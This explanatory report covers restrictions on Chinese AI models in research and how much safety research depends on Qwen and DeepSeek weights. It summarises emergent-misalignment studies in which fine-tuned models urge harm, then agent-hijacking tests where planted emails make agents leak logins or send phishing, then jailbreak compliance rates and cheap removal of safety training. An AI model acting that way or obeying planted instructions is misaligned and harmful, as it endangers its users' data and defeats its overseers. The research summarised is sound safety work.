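# Bans and legal restrictions on using Chinese AI models in research

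## What exactly is banned when a Chinese AI model is banned?

Since January 2025, governments and universities in many countries have restricted the use of Chinese AI models. The first target was DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose chatbot had just become the most downloaded app in the United States. By late 2026, members of Congress were proposing rules for nearly every large Chinese developer. The restrictions matter particularly to researchers because these companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, and much published AI research, including safety research, uses those models.

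Press reports call most of these measures bans, but they do different things. One keeps university staff from opening an app on the campus network. Another would keep a software company from selling to the federal government if its product contains a Chinese model. To understand how a given ban affects a researcher, one has to know what kind of thing a model is and where it runs when she uses it.

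### Weights, developers and derivatives

A trained language model is a file of billions of numbers, called its *weights*. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. A separate program then loads the weights and uses them to calculate replies to the user. This program need not come from the developer, so anyone who has the file can run the model without the developer. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights the developer has published for download. Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that the developer may still keep the training data and the code private.

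DeepSeek's R1, the model that set off the first bans, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they fill about 670 gigabytes, which is too much for a laptop but manageable for a university computing cluster. DeepSeek released them under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and resell them.

Four Chinese developers matter most here. DeepSeek is an offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer, and US lawmakers have sometimes named the two together. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, whose K3 version came close to the best American models when it appeared in July 2026. Zhipu makes the GLM models and is on the *Entity List*, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.

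People often modify published weights. They fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples, merge several models into one, or compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely so that it fits on cheaper hardware. They also train new models on an old one's outputs, which is called distillation. Amazon, for example, offers its cloud customers several smaller models trained this way to mimic R1. All these methods produce *derivative models*. Christakis reports in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that a search for R1 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, returned more than 1,000 derivatives, and that 63% of new fine-tuned models there build on Chinese ones. A derivative may not keep the original model's name. Composer 2, a model in the American coding tool Cursor, started out as a version of Kimi.

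### One prompt, three routes

Suppose a researcher at an American university wants R1 to summarise the transcript of an interview with a study participant. She can do this in three ways.

The easiest way to use DeepSeek on the transcript is to paste it into the company's app or website, which sends the text to China. DeepSeek states in its privacy policy, last updated in February 2026, that it directly collects, processes and stores users' personal data there. It also collects the user's IP address and device identifiers. It shares data with other firms in its corporate group, for purposes including model training, and may hand data to law enforcement and public authorities where it believes in good faith that this is necessary. The people who could read the transcript therefore include DeepSeek's staff, its affiliates and service providers, and Chinese officials. Outsiders might see it too.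 Christakis recounts that in January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the public internet, containing over a million lines of chat histories and secret access keys.

An early warning about DeepSeek came from security researchers who found code in its web login page that could send some login information to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company that US authorities have barred from operating in the country (Fortune, 2025). The finding did not cover what people typed into the chat.

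DeepSeek also sells access through an API, a programming interface that lets other software send prompts to its servers. An app with an American name may therefore be sending its users' text to DeepSeek without their knowledge. Under DeepSeek's policy, the app's developer is responsible for telling users what happens to their data.

The researcher can instead use a US company that runs R1 on its own machines. Amazon's cloud division has offered the model since 30 January 2025, ten days after its release, according to AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock*. The transcript goes to the US host, the host's copy of the weights produces the summary, and DeepSeek receives nothing. Microsoft, which runs a competing service, writes that it shares no logs or content with the developers of the models it hosts, and that its servers have no live connection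 to them. The transcript still leaves the university, however, and Amazon may store or review prompts and replies in limited circumstances under the terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, told Reuters in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that its Chinese models run only through approved American providers.

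DeepSeek's app and the American host are both *hosted services*, meaning that the user's text goes to a model on someone else's servers. In *local use*, the researcher downloads the weights and runs them on hardware that she or the university controls, and the model summarizes the transcript on that machine. If the machine is offline, only people with access to it, such as the lab's system administrators, could see the text. Hugging Face may have a record that somebody at the university downloaded R1, but it can't see what she asked the model. AWS also tells customers that the standalone R1 model is separate from DeepSeek's data collection.

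Being offline matters because, under R1's official configuration, the user is asked to let the loading software run code that comes with the model, and on a connected machine that code could in principle send data out. Running the model locally also doesn't change its behaviour, which is the basis for a separate set of security arguments.

All three routes are "using DeepSeek" in the everyday sense, and they might produce similar summaries. A rule against the app covers only the first route, while a rule against any AI that DeepSeek has developed could cover all three, including the copy on the offline machine.

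### Five kinds of restriction

In rough order of reach, from the narrowest to the broadest, the rules are these:

| Kind of rule | Whom it binds | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| Device and network ban | People using an institution's equipment, accounts or connections | Usually an app or website, sometimes a company |
| Procurement ban | A government body, sometimes its contractors | Usually one or more companies, sometimes also software built on their models |
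| Condition on research money | Whoever takes the grant or contract, and often their subcontractors | Usually a company or a country |
| Data-transfer rule | Whoever collects or sends the protected data | A type of data and where it may go, with no need to name an app, company or model |
| General ban on obtaining weights | Everyone in the country | The models themselves, by developer or by country of origin |

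A device and network ban can be very specific. The University of British Columbia restricts DeepSeek's apps on any device used for university business, including personal ones, but expressly permits the downloaded model (UBC, 2025). The researcher with the transcript would have to stop using the app there, but could run R1 in her lab. Washington University in St. Louis drew the same distinction less confidently. In *Specific guidance on the use of generative AI*, Minton told staff and students that DeepSeek was not safe for non-public university information, and that the university could not yet say whether local versions were safe.

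Procurement bans tend to cover more of the underlying technology, because their drafters usually start from the developer. An agency ordered to stop using a company's AI may have to delete a model even if it has never sent data to China. The rule can also cover other firms' products that use the model. Under H.R. 10670, a House bill of October 2026, an American company that built its software on a restricted Chinese model could lose its federal customers, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). Such rules affect academics mainly when they work in a government laboratory or under a government contract.

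Funders can write a similar ban into the terms of a grant, and the university accepts it by taking the money. Contracts often add a *flow-down* clause, which requires the main contractor to pass the rule on to every subcontractor. A university group two or three steps away from the agency may then be bound by a term it had no part in negotiating. These conditions normally apply to the project, so the same researcher might be free to run Qwen on work funded by someone else. Some rules also contain a *research exception*, which allows otherwise forbidden use for research or testing, usually with approval.

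Data-transfer rules restrict sending personal data out of a jurisdiction. In Europe the main one is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Several regulators have objected that DeepSeek's app transfers Europeans' data to China. Christakis answers that the GDPR's chapter on international transfers does not apply, because the Chinese company collects text directly from users and no European company transfers it. His reading follows the European regulators' own joint guidelines, and under it the GDPR's duties on lawfulness, transparency and security still apply. The transfer issue hardly comes up when the model is run locally, since no personal data has to leave Europe.

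A general ban would forbid people to obtain the weights, regardless of purpose or funding. Officials have discussed the Entity List more than any other instrument. The list controls exports to a company, and Zhipu's case suggests that a listing does not by itself stop Americans from obtaining the company's weights. Zhipu is on the list, but in November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) was still warning that the weights of its newest model were publicly available. Press accounts may therefore overstate the effect of a listing. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a news report from July, says a listing would effectively block American access to a developer's technology without a licence.

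Derivative models complicate every rule that names a developer or a model. For example, an American company made Composer 2 from Kimi, so it is unclear whether Composer 2 counts as a Chinese model. A Senate proposal for the 2027 defence policy law would also cover models "substantially derived" from restricted ones, which would probably include Composer 2. It is less clear whether the phrase would include a small model trained partly on R1's answers and partly on other text.

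### From R1 to the end of 2026

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, at less than a twentieth of the price of OpenAI's nearest equivalent. The chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its market value between 24 and 27 January, Italy's data protection authority banned DeepSeek's service within 72 hours of taking up the case, and governments from Washington to Canberra began removing it from official devices. UBC's notice dates from that March. In December 2025 Congress added a provision against DeepSeek's AI in Defense Department systems to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defence policy law. Two House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models in April 2026. By June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing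 (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within days officials were again weighing procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings that would stop short of a ban. Three US security agencies issued a joint advisory in September, and H.R. 10670 followed on 1 October. In mid-November Reuters reported that the administration was considering requiring companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Two days later the House committees published their findings with 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

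As of October 2026, the United States had no general ban on downloading Chinese model weights. CTB with Zhou Zhou found no broad prohibition in the commercial market and no new Entity List action against the open-weight developers. In November, Reuters wrote that officials had "stopped short of restricting or taking punitive action against Chinese AI companies", and the disclosure plan appealed to them partly because it would impose no new restrictions. None of the House recommendations that Smalley lists would forbid a private person, or a university working without federal money, from downloading and running a Chinese model.

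## How much does safety research depend on Qwen and DeepSeek?

A ban on Chinese weights would do little harm to safety research if few safety researchers used Chinese models, but nobody seems to have counted how many do. The best figures cover science as a whole, so any estimate for safety research has to combine them with evidence from individual experiments.

### Model use across the sciences

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21.3 million full-text papers for the names of 98 families of language models. Some names are ambiguous, since "Solar" usually has to do with the sun and not the language model SOLAR, and a paper may mention Qwen only in its review of earlier work. Dunivin therefore trained three small language models to classify passages. The first checks that an ambiguous name refers to a model. The second checks that the paper's authors used the model, which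 includes training, fine-tuning and testing it. The third removes statements disclosing that ChatGPT helped the authors write the paper or search the literature.

This census of Chinese models in research itself relied on a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to label the 1,500 passages used to train a smaller classifier that identifies authors' use of models. Dunivin first checked DeepSeek-V4-Flash against 150 passages coded by hand. On passages held back from training, the classifier agreed with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's labels 89% of the time.

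After this filtering, 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 remained. About 40% used a single model family and the rest used two or more. Dunivin treats the single-family papers as the better guide to preference, since their authors had to settle on one. In a paper that compares many models, Qwen may appear simply because readers expect to see it. The shares for the first half of 2026 were:

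| Model family | Developer | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | OpenAI (US) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | Meta (US) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini | Google (US) | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude | Anthropic (US) | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek (China) | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | Google (US) | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | Mistral AI (France) | 0.8% | 12.1% |

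Open-weight families made up 44.0% of the single-family papers. Qwen accounted for 49.9% of those open-weight choices, and Chinese families together for 60.5%. As recently as 2023, GPT models accounted for 80.9% of single-family papers, and Llama still appeared in 58.7% of multi-family papers in 2024. Across both groups, Qwen appears in just under half of the papers from the first half of 2026 (21,555 of 45,125), and DeepSeek in about 18%.

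Much of this use takes place in China, where American bans do not apply. Dunivin could find a country for the first or last author's institution in 48,129 of the single-family papers. After adjustment for date and field, papers with a Chinese institution had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model in 2026. Papers with no visible link to China had a 9.2% chance of using one and an 18.5% chance of using an open-weight model from elsewhere, so about a third of the open-weight models used in those papers were Chinese. The true share may well be higher, because Dunivin could find a country for only 39.5% of the Qwen papers from 2026.

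*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller divide, with American and Chinese researchers engaging with Chinese open models at broadly comparable rates. The two studies may measure different things. At least for papers by company researchers, Jin and colleagues traced references to a model, and an author can refer to Qwen without running it. Dunivin filtered out such mentions, so Dunivin's figures are the better guide to how much work a ban would interrupt.

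These figures are a poor guide to safety research. Dunivin sorted papers by academic field, and computer science, the main topic of 70.9% of the multi-family papers, covers far more than safety. The count also leaves out where each model ran. Sending prompts to DeepSeek's own servers counts as open-weight use, just as running R1 on an offline cluster does, although many of the bans treat the two differently.

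Safety researchers may need open weights more than most scientists do. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) sorts what researchers do with language models into eight kinds of use. Prompting a model, including to test its safety, requires only a chat window or an API. The other seven, which include fine-tuning a model and examining its internals, always or nearly always require the weights. In 137 papers that used closed models, Miller and colleagues found almost nothing but prompting. A safety researcher who wants to train a model to misbehave and then examine what changed inside it will almost always need the weights.

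Until recently, researchers who needed model weights did not have to use Chinese ones. In papers from 2019 to 2024, Miller and colleagues counted 258 uses that needed weights. The two Qwen generations in their sample accounted for 17 of these, compared with 108 for Llama 2 and Llama 3. WIRED reporters later went through more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. They found Qwen in more than 60 papers by American authors, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026). That is a small number for such a large conference, though many NeurIPS papers involve no language model.

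### Emergent misalignment, mostly on Qwen

The dependence is easier to see in a single line of research. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on examples of code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves or argued for eradicating humanity. Betley's team called this *emergent misalignment*. The finding worried people because companies routinely fine-tune models on narrow tasks.

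The cause was awkward to investigate in GPT-4o because OpenAI lets customers fine-tune the model through an API but not inspect its weights or save copies partway through training. Among the other models that Betley's team tried, the effect was strongest in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-weight programming model that anyone could download.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared three versions of a Qwen model. Alibaba had trained the base version only to continue text, and had trained the instruct version to act as an assistant as well. The misaligned version was the instruct model after further training on insecure code. Giordani took a harmful answer from the original emergent misalignment experiment, a wish to kill humans who are dangerous to the speaker, and calculated the probability that each version assigned to each word. In the instruct version, the probabilities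 fell as the answer became more unethical. In the base and misaligned versions, they stayed high and followed similar patterns. Giordani concluded that training on insecure code had eroded the model's safety training and allowed earlier tendencies to return, rather than teaching it anything new.

Giordani also paired pieces of insecure code with either an ordinary request or one explaining that the code was for teaching. For each pair, Giordani computed the gradient, the direction in which training on that example would push the weights. The gradients for the two framings were often unrelated and sometimes opposed, even though the code was identical. Betley's team had found that the teaching version does not cause misalignment, so the difference in gradients fits the behaviour, though Giordani does not claim that it proves the cause. Every step of this work needed access to the weights, and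 the main comparison also needed a published base model.

Later experiments used smaller models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has a tenth as many weights. They fine-tuned one copy on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. They asked each copy 168 questions on other subjects, repeating each question eight times. The medical copy gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial copy 34.5% and the sports copy 27.3%.

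Haseeb and Tahir wanted to know whether the three copies went wrong in the same place. They looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, and ranked 368 of them by how far each pushed the model towards misaligned answers. Three heads came in the top five for every copy. During a new round of questions, the researchers replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

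| Training data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This last test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, so the exact sizes of the reductions are uncertain. The difference from random heads is large for finance and sports but modest for medicine.

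Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*. They trained models to pick out their own writing from pairs of article summaries, one by the model and one by Anthropic's Claude. They used GPT-4.1 and two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, both of them Chinese. On Qwen, this training led to the lowest average misalignment on two of three datasets when it came before the harmful fine-tuning, but it reduced misalignment less than any of the alternatives when it came afterwards. Ordinary training on correct medical or financial advice was the most effective method at that stage.

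*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) has the broadest comparison. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, once on insecure code and once on secure code, then repeated this with a second random seed. Each fine-tuned model completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 finished that sentence with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described a confrontation with a gun after training on insecure code.

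Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed clear emergent misalignment with both seeds. Three models showed it with one seed, and seven never did. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the consistency to size, since both models have more than 200 billion weights. But every open model of that size in their sample was Chinese. A team without access to Chinese weights could have run the same experiment and found no open model that reliably showed the effect.

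The practical advice in Schreiber and Goldstein's paper also came from having the weights. By saving copies of the models during training, they could see that the models learned the coding task first and became misaligned later. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93.3% of the skill by step 8 of 40, with no detectable misalignment, so stopping there would have avoided the problem. With GPT-4o, they had no intermediate copies and could only slow the training.

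Haseeb and Tahir's model is far smaller than these but still became misaligned. The training data probably explains much of the difference in results. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but about 42% misalignment after training on medical data.

### Why researchers chose these families

Dunivin could not identify researchers' motives. Most papers do not explain their choice of model, but Tagade and colleagues do. They call Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct "the standard open-weight model organism" for emergent misalignment, by analogy with fruit flies and mice in biology, and they preferred models used in earlier studies over newer ones. Domingues and colleagues point out that a misalignment rate depends on the training data, the questions, the model that grades the answers and the thresholds for counting an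 answer as misaligned. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets using one procedure, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways. A researcher who also changes the model may not be able to tell what caused a different result. This is a good reason to reuse models, but the habit also keeps a model family in use after better ones appear.

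Hardware is probably a large part of why Qwen became standard. At one byte per weight, the model that Haseeb and Tahir used fills about 3 gigabytes and the 32-billion-weight Qwen about 32, while R1 fills 670. Miller and colleagues note that models with 7 to 70 billion weights can probably run on one graphics processor or a small group of them. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, ran Qwen, Gemma and Llama models of 2 to 9 billion weights on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card.

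Alibaba has catered to such users more thoroughly than anyone else. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts 66 models in the Qwen3 series. In February 2026, six small ones were downloaded from Hugging Face as often as all the models the report tracked from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Automated systems make many of those downloads, so the figure doesn't show how many people use the models. Derivative models are a better sign of deliberate use, and 69% of the new ones that month were built on Qwen, compared with 11% on Llama. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that Qwen3.5, released the same month, was also available in small sizes and compressed variants meant for local use. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that Chinese developers more widely prioritize efficiency. DeepSeek, though, is best known for very large models, which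 may be why so few researchers choose it as their only model.

Base versions matter for experiments like Giordani's, but they explain less of the preference for Chinese models, because Google and Meta release them too. The character-counting study also used matching base and instruct versions from those two companies.

Chinese and American models differ more clearly in their licences. Nathan Lambert, in a passage quoted by Willison, writes that Llama and Gemma have "very restrictive licenses" compared with their Chinese counterparts, and that this could lead an IT department to reject them. Lambert works on OLMo, a rival open model, so he has an interest in making this point. But licences matter for safety research because researchers who deliberately make a model misaligned often want to publish it so that others can check their results. R1's MIT licence lets them do so without asking permission.

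Researchers also want models that resemble the most capable systems, because those are the ones they worry about. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* attributes the adoption of Chinese open models mainly to their being the smartest available. Lambert and Brand date the Chinese lead on Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models, to December 2024. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* listed Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu as publishing the weights of frontier models. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, had published only the weights of less capable models. Qwen's popularity therefore owes more to convenience than to being the best open model.

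DeepSeek's R1 also appealed to researchers because it writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a researcher who runs it locally can read all of that text, edit it and see whether the answer changes. This helps them study whether the written reasoning reflects what actually drives the answer, an unsettled question in AI safety. If it does, people could catch a model planning something harmful by reading its reasoning. A common test adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model then switches to B, the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint. The test requires the full text of the reasoning, and some developers of closed models show users only a summary.

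### Specimen, instrument or subject

Most of these experiments used Qwen to study questions that aren't specific to it. Haseeb and Tahir studied how narrow training spreads through a language model, and Qwen2.5-3B was a convenient model to use. Another model family might have worked, if the effect appears there in the same form. Some researchers already reduce their dependence on Qwen by testing several families. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning, on the same data, to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B. Without Qwen, the study would have had two models left, both American.

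Some studies need a model with a particular trait. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), which tested whether safety instructions have different effects in different languages, used Qwen3-Next because its training data included a great deal of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The study compared it with GPT-4o-mini in 80 simulations, half in Japanese and half in English. A replacement would need similar training data, which limits the options. Researchers can also lose access to hosted models. The study's first choice, Qwen 2.5 72B, was dropped when it was no longer available through an API.

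Safety researchers also use Chinese models to grade other models' answers. Haseeb and Tahir, for example, had a DeepSeek model grade the answers from their Qwen models. Domingues and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini as graders, so a grader need not be Chinese. But changing the grader can change the measured misalignment rate even when the answers are identical, so a laboratory that had to switch midway through a project would need to regrade its earlier answers.

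Research about Chinese models can't be done on other models instead. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested how easily attacks could make models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion weights, produce harmful material. The three safest families were OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3. Qwen3-Next and a Qwen3 update from July 2025 were much safer than earlier Qwen models. But Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air did worse than Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model more than a year older. So did ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, one of the two open-weight models that Tagade and colleagues used.

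The researchers also tested the smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. These were consistently less safe than the original models DeepSeek had built them from. Amazon hosts several of the distilled models, so the finding matters even to American companies that have never sent DeepSeek any text.

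## What risks are the bans meant to prevent, and which remain when a model runs locally?

Officials who restrict Chinese models usually give several reasons at once. The best known is that users' data ends up in China, a risk that depends entirely on where the model runs. Censorship remains when a model runs locally because the developer trains it into the weights. Some of the other reasons have little to do with the person using the model. For example, a university's ban does not stop a criminal from using a Chinese model to break into a bank.

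### The House committees' case

The fullest official statement of these reasons is *Beijing's AI Playbook*. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) released the 50-page report on 20 November 2026. The committees began their investigation in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three companies provided documents and briefed committee staff, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The committees also received classified briefings and met privately with federal agencies, industry representatives and academic researchers.

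Airbnb said that one of its customised Qwen models helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had deployed 25 model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Kimi's role in Anysphere's Composer 2 became public only when an independent developer identified it. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), based on roughly the first 20 pages of the House report, found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law.

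The committees reached five findings, which Bot Mutiny summarises along with some of the figures behind them:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and the use is hard to track because downloading a model requires no business relationship with its developer. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading model-sharing site over the previous year.
2. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, customisable and nearly as good as the best. The top American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking that the committees consulted, behind six Chinese ones.
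3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. American firms also sell training data to Chinese laboratories, a trade that Forbes puts at about $500 million a year.
4. Beijing uses open weights, state support and low prices to make other countries dependent on Chinese models, and the developers have begun to charge for what they used to give away.
5. The risks grow as the models become more capable, and their behaviour may differ from that of other models in ways that ordinary tests miss.

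Only the fifth finding deals with what a model might do to the person running it. The others are mostly about markets and competition between states, which helps explain why the committees' remedies go well beyond data protection.

Their 12 recommendations fall into five groups: building an American alternative, finding out which models are running, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, penalising illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that the chairmen want the government to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use their products. They also propose a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They would bar Chinese models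 from federal systems and federal contract work, apart from a narrow waiver process, and from high-risk functions of critical infrastructure. They also want the government to test Chinese models systematically.

### User data in China

Running a model locally removes most of this risk. The researcher who summarises her interview transcript on an offline machine sends no data to DeepSeek. According to IANS, the committees acknowledged that companies are also much less likely to send users' data straight to China if they host the models on American servers.

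A machine that runs a model locally may still be online, however. If the researcher has given the model tools, such as an email account or a web browser, it may send text out by mistake or because an attacker has manipulated it. The remedy is to isolate the machine or remove the tools, as it would be for an American model. A university worried only about data therefore has little reason to ban the model's weights, and the University of British Columbia does not ban them.

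Banning downloaded models could make the data problem worse. Gomes argues that restrictions without an approved alternative push people towards channels that nobody monitors. He cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey covered AI tools in general, so it doesn't show how many people would go back to DeepSeek's app if they lost the downloaded model.

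### Censorship and slanted answers

Much of the public evidence about how Chinese models behave comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models' answers contained four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models' answers.

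The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, has an interest in such results, and the Commerce Secretary greeted them with the words "American AI dominates". But CAISI's unfavourable findings are easier to trust because it also publishes findings that favour Chinese developers. For example, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

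CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally instead of using the developer's API, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. For local use, this matters as much as the scores, because it means the slant in the answers must come from the weights and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

The slant also varies with the language of the question. In November 2025 CAISI questioned Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages and calculated the average share of CCP talking points its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, as high as for R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It was 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions since September, so these percentages cannot be compared with the earlier results.

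A Chinese model's political slant hardly matters for much safety research. Haseeb and Tahir asked which parts of a small Qwen model spread bad medical advice into other subjects, and the model's answers about Taiwan have no obvious bearing on that. The slant matters more when a Chinese model grades answers about politics, or when researchers compare a model's behaviour across languages and might mistake censorship for some other effect. Researchers who have the weights can at least measure the slant under controlled conditions and try to train it out.

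### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In its 2025 tests, CAISI applied a common jailbreaking technique to overtly malicious requests. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of these requests, while the American models complied with 8%.

*Agent hijacking* can happen even when the user has no malicious intent. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email. CAISI describes hijacking as an attack in which someone inserts malicious instructions into data the agent may read, such as an email telling it to forward the user's passwords. In CAISI's simulated office, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave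 away login details.

CAISI measured these weaknesses in downloaded weights, so they remain when the model runs locally. The harm they can do depends on what the agent can access. An instruction hidden in the interview transcript might spoil the researcher's summary, but a model with no tools and no network can't send her passwords anywhere. If she lets an agent read her email and browse the web, running the model on her own hardware gives little protection against such instructions.

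Not all Chinese models share DeepSeek's record on agent hijacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a model from Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It planted attacks in synthetic emails, calendar entries and documents, each designed to make the agent carry out one of four malicious tasks. For each combination, CAISI used the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, and none hijacked GLM-5.2.

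CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist the attacks longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that required it to build a working attack on a piece of software and contained no openly malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

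CAISI tested the American models with the extra safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic add to their hosted services, which can include separate programs that screen requests. GLM-5.2 had only the refusals trained into its weights. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between products, but it is weaker evidence of how the models themselves differ.

CAISI points out that anyone with the weights can also remove a model's refusals. Users can do the same to American open-weight models and even some closed ones. Gomes describes work by Qi and colleagues, who undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. The same method worked on Llama 2. A rule against Chinese weights alone would still leave many models whose safeguards users can remove.

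The figures that officials quote for DeepSeek are also getting old, because they describe models from 2025. CAISI's published evaluation of the newer V4 Pro, from May 2026, covers capability and cost but not hijacking, jailbreaks or censorship.

### Insecure code

Bot Mutiny reports that the House committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek's code for this in November 2025. Such an experiment keeps the coding task the same and changes only the political detail, so any difference in the number of flaws must come from that detail. For example, a programmer who asks for a login page for a Tibetan charity might get less secure code than one who asks for the same page for a bakery.

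Such an effect would not prove intent. The experiments on emergent misalignment show that training a model on one narrow subject can change its behaviour on others. A developer who trained a model to treat certain topics as unwelcome might accidentally make it write worse code when those topics come up.

Isolating the machine is little help here, because people usually write code to run it somewhere else. If the weights produce the flaw, it is in the code whether the model ran on a server in Hangzhou or on the researcher's own computer. The usual defences are human review and scanning for known weaknesses, which careful programmers apply to code from any model. The risk is smallest when the code never leaves the laboratory, for instance when a researcher generates flawed programs on purpose to study them.

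### Hidden behaviour in the weights

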